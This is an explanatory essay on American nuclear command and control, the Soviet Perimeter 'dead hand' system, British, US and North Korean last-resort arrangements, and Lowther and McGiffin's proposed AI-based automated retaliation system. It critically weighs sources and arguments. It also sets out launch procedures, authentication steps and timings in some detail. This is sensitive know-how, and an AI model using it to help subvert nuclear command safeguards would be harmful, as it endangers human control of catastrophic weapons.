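# An American "dead hand": proposals for automated nuclear retaliation and the place of AI in nuclear command and control

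## How the United States decides on and orders a nuclear launch

A dead hand system uses machines to order nuclear retaliation, or pass on the authority for it, when a country's leaders do not. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case an attack cut off or killed its leadership. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, argued that the United States may need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. They argued this more firmly five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. They worry that newer weapons leave a president too few minutes to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order. At present, a chain of sensors and officers leads to one person, the president, and another chain leads from the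 president to the weapons.

A first strike is a nuclear attack by the side that moves first, usually imagined as an attempt to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation by the country that was attacked. Deterrence depends on the second strike, because a government that expects devastating retaliation however it attacks has little reason to begin. Retaliation requires surviving weapons and a surviving person with the authority to order their use, who must know what has happened and be able to reach the forces. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting the links they would use to give orders.

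The sensors, people, procedures and links used to decide on and order a nuclear launch are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put the number of separate systems at 250, on the ground, in the air and in space, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, as summarised in Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), lists five functions of NC3: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, holding conferences between the president and advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. NC3 must satisfy what specialists call the always/never rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their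 use and never work otherwise.

### From a heat signature to the president

American satellites detect the launch of a large ballistic missile anywhere in the world almost at once. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which the United States began deploying in 2011, sense the heat of the rocket's exhaust. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the most detailed public account of what happens next. It draws partly on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former planner on the Joint Staff. Much of the procedure is classified, so any such account relies on what former officials are willing to describe.

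The satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and forward it to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command give their commanders a first judgement of how confident they are that an attack is under way. Other intelligence and the political situation also matter, so a launch detected during a crisis is more likely to be reported to the president than the same launch in a calm period.

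Next, five large ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can track missiles in mid-flight at a range of about 3,000 miles and estimate where they will land. Knight-Boyle estimates that the radars first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched. Comparing satellite and radar data follows a rule that officials call dual phenomenology, under which a warning should draw on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Infrared sensors detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other. Hays traces the Pentagon's present guidance to two false alarms, one caused by a training tape in 1979 and the other by a failed computer chip in 1980.

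Dual phenomenology improves the advice that reaches the president, but it does not prevent a launch before the second sensor confirms the attack. The satellite report arrives first, and a president could already be in conference before the radars provide any data. Knight-Boyle notes that he might order a launch at that point.

News of the event moves up the chain of command through a series of conference calls. Junior officers and analysts try to confirm it, then more senior people join, and eventually the defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer in charge at the Pentagon center would probably skip the intermediate steps. Meanwhile, aides would be moving the president to the bunker under the White House, an aircraft or the motorcade, all of which have the necessary communications.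 Some advisers who should be on the call may be unreachable.

### The choice and the order

When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon centre convenes a formal decision conference. A military officer who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds communications equipment and the "black book" of strike options. Officials prepare these options long before any crisis. The president first gives guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions. Strategic Command's planners then match weapons to targets, while lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, officials cut it down to a version that a former aide compared to a Denny's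 breakfast menu.

A president may also decide to wait, or ask for an option that is not in the book. Planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a new plan for hundreds of them would take longer than a crisis allows. The United States therefore already does its planning in peacetime and leaves the choice among the plans for the crisis. Lowther and McGiffin want presidents to make that choice in advance.

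To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code, which popular accounts call the nuclear code, proves to the officers receiving the order that the speaker is the president, but it does not launch the weapons. The officers then turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, and the codes that crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that this could take one minute.

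What follows depends on the weapon:

- **Land-based missiles.** Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew checks the message against sealed codes from a safe, enters the plan and turns its keys at the set time. Two crews are enough, so the missiles would leave even if the other six officers refused. They could fire about two minutes after the order arrives.
- **Submarines.** These stay submerged and receive the message by very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. The captain and the executive officer take the firing key from a safe, and a launch reportedly needs four people. The missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes.
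- **Bombers.** They are the slowest to arrive and the only ones a president can call back. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

People act at every stage of this sequence. The warning officers exercise judgement, while the launch crews mostly verify that the order is genuine rather than judge whether it is wise.

Under the rule of sole authority, the president alone decides whether to launch. He may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and the Congressional Research Service explains that neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. The National Security Council first wrote the rule down in 1948, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. Practice was looser at first. The directive to use the bomb on Japan went out in July 1945 on the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, and Knight-Boyle thinks Harry Truman's exclusion from much of the planning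 helps explain why he took control of the weapons that August. Hays describes the defense secretary as sharing the president's legal authority, but the other accounts give the secretary only an advisory role, and the Pentagon's 2024 wording names only the president.

Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, such as one that ignores the requirement to distinguish military targets from civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to refusal. Officers would have plenty of time to consult if a president proposed a strike unprompted, but very little if missiles were on the way.

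### Minutes, and what the deadline is for

A land-based missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast takes about 15 minutes or less. To respond before the attack lands, the United States has to detect and assess it, hold the conference and launch its own missiles within that time. Analysts estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to hear the facts, review the options and decide. That estimate is for a particular scenario, and no procedure sets the figure. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes.

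The deadline applies only to launch under attack, which means firing after sensors have detected incoming missiles and before they land. (Usage varies: Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for firing after the first detonations.) The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. A president who rides out an attack on the missile fields may lose many of the silo-based missiles, whose positions are fixed and known, but will learn for certain that the attack was real and how large it was, and probably who launched it. The country could still retaliate without the silos, because submarines at sea might well survive and bombers could have left their bases earlier in the crisis.

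Whether presidents are really free to wait is disputed. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that American policy is built to push a president towards launching under attack, because missiles on high alert in vulnerable silos create pressure to launch them before they are destroyed. Critics of prompt launch add that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War and that a president who could not launch so quickly would have to wait for better information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports defenders' reply that nothing requires the president to order a launch and that the country has forces that can survive an attack. The public record does not show which response the war plans favour, and Hays regards that ambiguity as deliberate.

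The defenders are right about the rules, and the submarines would still give a president who waited the weapons to retaliate. But the Congressional Research Service treats possible damage to the command system as a more important reason for haste than saving the missiles. The president can wait until after a strike to retaliate only if someone with the authority to order a launch survives and can still reach the submarines.

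### If the president or the command centres are lost

The United States has spent decades on the communications half of that problem. If the Pentagon centre is destroyed, its work can pass to the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 built as a flying headquarters for the president and the defense secretary. The Air Force keeps one ready to take off within minutes. Strategic Command's backup is the E-6B, a converted Boeing 707. It trails a long wire antenna to send orders to submarines, and its crew can also launch land-based missiles if the underground control posts are disabled. Hays notes that both aircraft depend on airfields, refuelling and safe airspace, and that the E-4B airframes are old. Replacements are planned, but the Navy's successor to the E-6B will take over only the link to the submarines, and in December 2025 the Air Force was still inviting industry to discuss who would build an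 aircraft for the E-6B's other roles.

Aircraft preserve the means of sending an order after a decapitation strike. From public information, it is fairly clear how that order would travel but much less clear who would give it. If a president dies, the vice president succeeds, followed by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then members of the cabinet. A large attack on Washington could kill several of them at once, or leave the survivors unable to find out who was now president. Hays writes that if the ground centres fail, a general or admiral aboard the airborne command post, with a staff of about 20, has the power to direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing down authority. He also finds no public evidence that American submarines carry sealed letters of instruction like those British prime ministers write for their submarine captains.

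### Three things called AI

The Pentagon defines artificial intelligence as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human ...". This definition covers very different kinds of software, and people arguing about NC3 often switch from one kind to another.

The oldest sort is a set of fixed rules. Programmers write out in advance what the machine should do, and it does the same thing every time. For example, a warning computer might raise an alert whenever a heat source passes a certain brightness and climbs along a missile's path. Warning systems have long used this kind of automation. The United States began work in the early 1950s on SAGE, a computerised air-defence network for tracking Soviet bombers, and both superpowers were automating parts of threat detection from the 1960s. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that SAGE might itself count as early AI, which shows how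 broadly the term can be used. Fixed rules could also order a launch. If something else has correctly identified the attack, an automatic reply requires only a table that pairs each type of attack with a response.

Machine learning could identify missile launches. Engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as infrared recordings of missile launches and of things that look like them, and it adjusts its internal settings until it sorts them well, so nobody has to write the rule for telling them apart. In their 2024 War on the Rocks article, Lowther and McGiffin propose algorithms for this job and note that existing sensors already collect abundant training data. Rocket launches are common, but no one has recorded a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so the data include no examples of one. Lowther and McGiffin had conceded in 2019 that a machine cannot learn nuclear war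 by playing it repeatedly, as one learned the board game Go.

Large language models are also built with machine learning, but they work on text. Developers train them on enormous quantities of writing to predict what comes next, and the models can then summarise reports, answer questions and recommend a course of action in ordinary prose. In a nuclear crisis, a model would fit most naturally in the conference, where it could condense intelligence for an officer or set out options. Its mistakes would appear as persuasive text rather than as false sensor readings. Lowther and McGiffin count language processing among the useful tools, but they mention chatbots only to illustrate how several techniques can work together.

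## Perimeter and other arrangements for retaliating after leaders are killed

Both the United States and the Soviet Union had flying command posts to prepare for a decapitation strike. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which combines sensors, a bunker and rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from retired Soviet officers and engineers, who began to talk about it around the end of the Cold War. They contradict one another on the most important point, whether a person makes the final decision.

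### How Perimeter works

One witness stands behind the best-known descriptions. Valery Yarynich was a colonel who served in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces and on the General Staff, the highest military body. David Hoffman, a former Moscow correspondent of the Washington Post, drew on him for the book *The Dead Hand* (2009), and so did Thompson (2009) for an article in Wired magazine. In their version, Perimeter works in five steps:

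1. In peacetime the system lies dormant. During a crisis, the leadership switches it on.
2. Sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, seismic shock and radiation.
3. If the sensors find them, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, somebody is presumably alive to give orders, and nothing further happens.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small duty crew deep in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
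5. If the crew decides to retaliate, it launches the command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to whatever missiles have survived.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) was the first widely read account of Perimeter and described it in technical detail. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles before he became a scholar of nuclear command. He wrote that the General Staff activates the system by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station, probably in a bunker 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that normally keep lower ranks from launching missiles on their own, so the station can issue a valid launch order without further help. A buried antenna carries that order to command rockets in silos or on mobile launchers as far as 600 miles away. The rockets fly for about 30 minutes and transmit the order to the missile fields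 below. According to Blair, the missiles there would fire without any action by their local crews.

Perimeter was one part of a larger network called Link, described in a 2018 Russian news agency report that the blog Russian Defense Policy translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* (2018). Three converted airliners would have carried the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff in a crisis. Each could trail an eight-kilometre antenna to send launch orders even if every underground command post had been destroyed. Other aircraft would have relayed the orders to distant regions and to submarines. The command rockets were for use if a surprise attack had already destroyed the ordinary means of communication.

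The Soviet military tested the rocket link on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles that day, fired 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. Blair later learned that the General Staff had sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and that the radio station near Moscow had passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 heavy missile, which flew from its silo to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The test is good evidence that the radio chain worked, but it provides little evidence about the sensors, because no nuclear weapon exploded. American trackers also could not have told from the two flights whether an officer or a circuit had released the order.

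### Whether a crew makes the last decision

Blair and Yarynich both describe a crew in the bunker, but they differ on what it does. According to Yarynich, the officers on duty receive the authority to launch and must decide whether to use it. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" without exercising any judgement, and everything else is automatic. Electronic devices detect the explosions and the loss of contact, then assemble and transmit the launch order.

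Blair, who had not worked on the system, relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and on American officials who confirmed important details. He named none of them in the article, so readers cannot tell which source supported which part of his account. The Independent reported in October 1993 that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

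*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains records of interviews with named Soviet generals, engineers and party officials. John Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst, conducted them over several years for a Pentagon contractor. One interviewee, Viktor Surikov, had spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems. In September 1993 he told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger that would use readings from seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The director of Surikov's institute approved the design, as did the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, evidently by then chief of the General Staff, turned it down on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and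 Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, similarly said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and halted the work. Hines (1995) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, that other Soviet generals regarded Danilevich as perhaps the most credible authority on how the General Staff's strategic thinking had developed.

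Other interviewees disagreed. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, put the interviews online. Its editors, Burr and Savranskaya (2009), write in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several interviewees described the automatic trigger as deployed, though for activation only in a crisis. They cite four men on the subject as a whole: Danilevich, Surikov, Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the party's department for the defence industry. Since Danilevich and Surikov denied that the trigger went into service, the claim that it did seems to rest on Kataev and Korobushin. If so, one of the men who said the trigger was deployed is the same man Surikov cited as a witness to its rejection.

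Surikov was well placed to know what became of his own design, and he had little to gain from reporting that his superiors rejected it. But Hines wrote up that interview from notes, not a recording, and Surikov worked in industry, so he may not have known everything that the General Staff later installed. Hines and his colleagues acknowledge that many of their subjects were uncomfortable with tape recorders and that the records vary in detail.

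Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, later supported the automatic version in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, writing that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently, although many conditions could block it. Russian Defense Policy, which summarised his article in English, guessed that he had some first-hand experience but noted that the newspaper mentioned none. Timoshenko also claimed that Russia took the system off duty in June 1995 under START I, an arms control treaty with the United States. Later Russian statements contradict that claim, which makes the rest of his account less reliable.

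Part of the disagreement is about names. Timoshenko used "Dead Hand" for the component of Perimeter that was supposed to confirm an attack and launch the rockets. Surikov used it for his sensor trigger. Hoffman also distinguishes a fully automatic "Dead Hand", which Soviet planners considered and dropped, from the Perimeter they built, which had officers in the bunker. Most other writers treat the two names as synonyms. It can therefore be true both that Perimeter works and that the Dead Hand, in Surikov's sense, never existed.

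Repetition has made the automatic version look better supported than it is. In 2007 Slate ran an article about the Soviet doomsday machine, prompted by a Times Literary Supplement review of a book by the historian P. D. Smith. The reviewer traced the story to Blair's revelations of 1993. The only sources behind these four publications are Blair's unnamed interviewees. The crew version has spread the same way. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* took the story from a Gizmodo post about Thompson's article, whose main source was Yarynich.

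Testimony from named sources suggests that a crew probably has a real decision to make, though no public document settles the matter. The officers would have permission given in advance and instruments showing nuclear explosions, but no word from Moscow and nobody to ask. Even if someone has to press the button, it is a separate question whether a choice made under those conditions amounts to human control.

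### Why Moscow built it

Soviet leaders feared that the United States would strike first. Virtually all the interviewees told Hines and his colleagues that they had thought the Americans were preparing to do so. They based this partly on satellite photographs, which showed that American missile silos had fairly weak overhead protection and stood close to one another and to their control centres. Soviet commanders reasoned that the missiles would not survive a Soviet first strike and so must be meant for an American one.

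They also doubted that their own forces could answer such an attack. Surikov said that the officials who understood Soviet communications, launchers and missiles did not believe these could survive an attack and then respond effectively, if at all. He said these officials therefore preferred to strike first if war seemed certain, and saw launch under attack as a much less attractive fallback. Some politicians, including Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister for most of the Brezhnev years, opposed both pre-emption and launching on warning. According to Burr and Savranskaya, political leaders later insisted that the military make retaliation a usable option, which meant harder silos, better warning and command rockets.

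Blair (2014) attributes the Soviet preference for sensors over trusted generals to political culture. American presidents gave some commanders conditional authority to launch, but Soviet leaders were used to controlling everything from the top and found delegating that power unacceptable. They dug deep bunkers and automated part of the process instead. Perimeter, as Yarynich describes it, still leaves the final decision to junior officers, but only after the leadership has switched the system on and only if the system determines that the leadership is gone, so no general can use it to start a war on his own.

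Yarynich gave a more surprising reason for building Perimeter, which was to restrain the Soviets' own leaders. If Soviet radar picked up something ominous but unclear, a leader who believed that he must launch at once or lose the ability to retaliate might start a nuclear war over a flock of geese. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the alarm was false, the system would stand down. If the attack was real, retaliation would follow even if he was dead. The argument relies on Thompson's point that nuclear explosions on one's own territory are far easier to confirm than a launch thousands of miles away. Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Soviet sources, said that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

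That reasoning depends on enough missiles surviving the first strike. Viktor Yesin, a general who headed the main staff of Russia's missile forces from 1994 to 1996, said in 2018 that by the time Perimeter operates, Russia will have few means left and can launch only the missiles that survived. A leader who waits still loses the rest, so some pressure to fire early remains. According to Blair's 2014 account, the Soviets adopted launch on warning alongside the dead hand. They evidently felt this pressure, since a leadership fully reassured by Perimeter would not have needed launch on warning. The claim that Perimeter was built for restraint comes from men speaking decades later, who had reason to present a system with a frightening reputation favorably. Perimeter probably did make waiting less dangerous for a Soviet leader, but nobody has produced a case in which a leader waited because of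 it.

### A deterrent that nobody announced

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but keeps it secret. The title character objects that the whole point is lost if you keep it a secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), published when Thompson's article appeared, took its title from that line. The objection is sound, because a threat can deter only people who know about it. Moscow did not announce Perimeter in the 1980s, and the Western public first heard of it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

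Yarynich's explanation of the system's purpose helps explain the secrecy. If Perimeter existed to reassure Soviet leaders that they could safely wait, only they had to know about it. Secrecy also helped protect the system, because an enemy who knew where the radio station and command rockets were could target them, and one who knew what the sensors measured could look for ways to cause false readings.

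The Russian report on Link, by contrast, cites experts who call the network, including its command rockets, one of the most important factors deterring an American attack. This is hard to believe of Perimeter in the 1980s. American planners certainly expected Soviet retaliation, but because of the number of Soviet missiles and submarines. If they did not know that a command rocket had flown in November 1984, the rocket cannot have made them more cautious. An announced system could have that effect, and Lowther and McGiffin want theirs to be known.

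### What Russian officials have said since

Yesin made the clearest recent statement in the same November 2018 interview with the Russian weekly Zvezda, when he said that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved". In the 1990s he held a command senior enough that he would have known about the system, but he had left that post long before the interview. He did not describe the improvements and, as Russian Defense Policy pointed out, he did not explain how the system is activated or whether it has sensors that allow it to act alone. He raised the subject while warning that Russia might adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if American missiles returned to Europe, so he had a political reason to make Russian forces sound formidable.

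In November 2020 Vladimir Putin spoke about nuclear command systems in general, urging officials to keep upgrading them "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today" (The Moscow Times, 2020). The newspaper's description of Perimeter came from earlier reports. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "dead hand" in July 2025 while publicly trading insults with Donald Trump. His remark was a taunt and contained no information about what the system can do.

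Russia therefore very probably keeps some form of Perimeter in service, but outsiders cannot judge its condition. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Thompson in 2009 that it was by then "just another cog in the machine". Its importance may depend on how well the rest of the system works. In December 2025, Podvig wrote in his newsletter, *Russian Nuclear Forces*, that only one Russian early-warning satellite appeared to be operational, though according to a later post the satellites "may not be dead yet". A country that cannot reliably detect launches has more use for a system that relies on detecting explosions, because ground sensors can do that without satellites.

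### How other countries prepare for the loss of their leaders

The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders through pre-delegation, giving named subordinates advance authority to launch under stated conditions. Dwight Eisenhower approved such instructions in the late 1950s, for an attack that left no time or no means to reach the president. According to Blair, versions of the arrangement lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and the authority extended to mid-grade generals and admirals as well as the most senior. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained declassified documents in which successive presidents set out the terms. The conditions resembled Perimeter's, notably loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on home soil. Blair called the arrangement America's own version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people holding launch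 authority.

The conditions are similar, but an officer with delegated authority can doubt what he is told. He can wait an hour, try another radio or refuse. He can also use his authority too soon, and a president hundreds of miles away could not prevent it. Blair wanted Washington to revoke pre-delegation for that reason. He presumed in 1993 that some form of it was still in effect, and the government has not disclosed the current rules.

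The United States also had command rockets. From the 1960s until 1991, the Air Force kept a few under the name Emergency Rocket Communications System. In later years, these were Minuteman missiles with a radio transmitter in place of the warhead. Officers would have recorded an Emergency Action Message in the transmitter and launched the rocket, which would have broadcast the message to bombers, submarines and missile crews within range. The hardware was similar to Perimeter's, but no sensor started the process, and a broken communications link did not change who had authority. An authorized person had to give the order before the rockets could transmit it.

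In Britain, a new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each submarine that carries nuclear missiles, and the letter stays in a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding, from a set of checks, that an attack has destroyed the British government. Nobody publishes the letters, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. Former officials have described the choices as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the matter to the commander's judgement, or putting the submarine under an ally's command. The procedure can be slow because a hidden submarine does not need to fire within minutes. Because the letters are secret, a prime minister can also order a commander not to fire without an enemy knowing.

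North Korea has made the most far-reaching public commitment to this kind of retaliation. A law that its parliament passed in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system of the nuclear forces. The same law reserves all decisions on nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un. The text does not mention sensors or computers, so "automatically" may mean only that officers must carry out a standing order without waiting for a new one. The condition for retaliating is wider than Perimeter's, because a conventional strike aimed at Kim could endanger the command system without any nuclear explosion. Unlike Perimeter, the law was publicized, and its likely purpose is to warn South Korea and the United States against trying to kill him.

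These arrangements differ in which steps they leave to machines. A machine may detect that an attack has happened or that the leaders are out of contact, transfer the authority to launch, or fire the weapons without a further human decision. Popular accounts can use "automatic" for any of these steps.

| Arrangement | Automatic detection | Automatic transfer of authority | Automatic launch | Who or what decides to retaliate |
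|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as Yarynich describes it | Yes, by sensors and checks on the links to the General Staff | Yes, to the duty crew, once leaders have activated the system | No | The crew in the bunker |
| Perimeter, as Blair described it in 1993 | Yes | Yes, to the radio station, once the General Staff has activated it | Yes, apart from mechanical steps by a small team | The machinery, after activation |
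| Surikov's trigger, which he said the General Staff rejected | Yes | No person receives authority | Yes | The sensors |
| American pre-delegation | No, officers judge whether the conditions hold | No, the president grants authority beforehand | No | The commander who holds the authority |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | No | No | No, the rocket only relays an order | Whoever has authority to give the order |
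| British letters of last resort | No, the submarine commander makes the checks | No, the commander opens the letter | No | The prime minister in advance, or the commander if the letter leaves it to him |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Not known | Not known | The law requires an automatic strike but describes no mechanism | Kim Jong Un in advance, through the plan; who or what would carry it out is not known |

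## What Lowther and McGiffin proposed

Whichever witness is right about Perimeter, it can order only one response, the launch of any surviving missiles. The system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in August 2019 would choose among several. It would also respond while enemy missiles were still in flight, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions on Russian soil. In 2019 they argued mainly that presidents had less and less time to respond to an attack, and they offered an AI-based command system as one of four remedies. In 2024 they dropped the other three and explained how the system might work.

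Both men had taught Air Force courses on nuclear command. McGiffin is a retired Air Force colonel who spent 17 years working with nuclear forces, and Lowther had held nuclear policy posts in the government.

### The 2019 argument

Their case for automation has five premises:

1. Deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. It must believe that it cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation, or stop American leaders from commanding their forces.
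2. Retaliation takes time, because people have to detect the attack, decide on a response and direct the forces to carry it out.
3. That time has been shrinking since the 1950s, when Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive. As missiles took over, Washington kept up by building better sensors and communications.
4. New Russian and Chinese weapons will shrink it further. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. A hypersonic glide vehicle can manoeuvre and hide its target until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, and an enemy might use them first against NC3 itself.
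5. The planned modernisation will not solve the problem, because it mostly replaces old equipment with newer versions.

They concluded that the United States "may need to develop" an automated response system based on AI.

A short warning matters only for launch under attack, and the five premises do not explain why the United States could not ride out the attack instead. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, an October reply to critics, Lowther (2019) feared that an attack would cut both the "thick line", the full peacetime network, and the "thin line", the smaller set of links built to survive a nuclear attack, before leaders had finished deciding. The argument therefore depends on the thin line failing as well as on the missiles being fast. Critics also challenged the premise about new weapons, and in *Whither Skynet?* O'Brien (2019)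 rejected it outright.

The 2019 article also uses the figure of six minutes for two different things, first a RAND engineer's estimate of a hypersonic cruise missile's flight time and later the most time a president may have to decide. The two cannot describe the same attack, because detecting the missile and reaching the president would take up part of the flight.

Lowther and McGiffin conceded that AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". Software that reads satellite data faster can save only part of the detection time. The larger saving comes from having the president decide before any attack, so that detection can lead straight to an order. Lowther later described this as a change from detect-decide-direct to "decide-detect-direct". Deciding in advance does not require AI. British prime ministers do it in handwritten letters to their submarine commanders.

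### Four remedies

One alternative was a more robust second strike. The United States could put its new land-based missiles on trucks and trains, as Russia has done with some of its missiles, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. This would have radically changed a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Lowther and McGiffin agreed that such a force might deter an attack, but objected that it meant accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to the nuclear forces and NC3.

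The objection about deaths also applies to Lowther and McGiffin's own proposal, because launching American missiles does not stop the enemy's from landing. A fast response might destroy some weapons the enemy had held back, but otherwise automation saves lives only by deterring the attack, and a force that could survive the attack would also deter it.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered preemption, a policy of striking first based on better intelligence about an enemy's preparations. "Kill or be killed" would become the motto of the nuclear forces. They called this antithetical to American values, but thought it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society. But signs of preparation are more ambiguous than a detected launch, so a misreading could start a nuclear war with a country that had not meant to attack.

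They also considered putting the adversary in equal danger. The United States could station cruise missiles or intermediate-range ballistic missiles near the adversary's borders and put nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. They hoped that if both sides were short of warning time, both would want to negotiate. Their precedent was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of such missiles. They recognised that if even one country, such as China, refused to negotiate, the policy could lead to an arms race. The policy would also give Russia more reason to rely on launch on warning or on Perimeter.

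The remaining option Lowther and McGiffin considered was an NC3 system based on AI that "detects, decides, and directs". They cited as an example a research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on software for identifying how separate events fit into a larger pattern. They thought AI was best suited to detecting an attack and deciding which planned option best met criteria that programmers had written. They also wrote that AI's failures were "numerous" and that experts' fears of losing control of it deserved attention.

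Lowther and McGiffin said their system would go further than Perimeter. They saw the Russian system as an automated "dead man" switch, whereas in theirs "the system itself would determine the response" from its own assessment of the threat. It could choose only among options that the president had approved. In *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) pointed out that the American system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation. This difference is probably more important, because a system that responds to missiles in flight has to act on doubtful alarms. According to Yarynich, Perimeter lets a leader wait out such alarms.

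Readers disagreed about how seriously to take the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that whether America built such a system, chose another of their options or did something else was "not our primary concern". They mainly wanted to show that current plans did not account for shrinking decision time. Field thought they clearly favored the AI option. Lowther complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man, and said that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to draw readers to a neglected subject. The article presents four options and admits drawbacks to each, but its title names only the "dead hand".

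### The 2024 design

By 2024, Lowther and McGiffin no longer presented the idea as one possibility among several. In War on the Rocks, they cited China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. Much of this concerns the number of weapons adversaries have, while the 2019 argument concerned the weapons' speed and how hard they are to detect. They wrote that greater numbers add to attack-time compression, but did not explain how a larger arsenal shortens a missile's flight time.

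Lowther and McGiffin also argued that the president would face a nuclear decision for the first time during a real attack. Military commands rehearse such decisions regularly, but according to them the president takes no part.

Lowther and McGiffin's remedy is a set of peacetime rehearsals. After the election, the new president would work through a range of possible first strikes on the United States with advisers and choose the response he would want to each. Those choices would then go into the system. The approach resembles the Rational Behavior Model, which the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous vessels. In that model, AI helps interpret sensor data, but the top-level decisions come from plans people made beforehand.

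The proposed system has two modes. In manual mode, software processes the warning data faster than the present system. Once the president is conferring with his advisers, it can show him the pre-selected response that best fits the attack, and he decides what to do. In automatic mode, the system detects the incoming weapons, finds the closest pre-selected response and authorises it. Lowther and McGiffin call this a "smart dead hand". In a nuclear crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that any strike would bring an automatic response. They hope this announcement would make the adversary hold back and let the crisis calm down.

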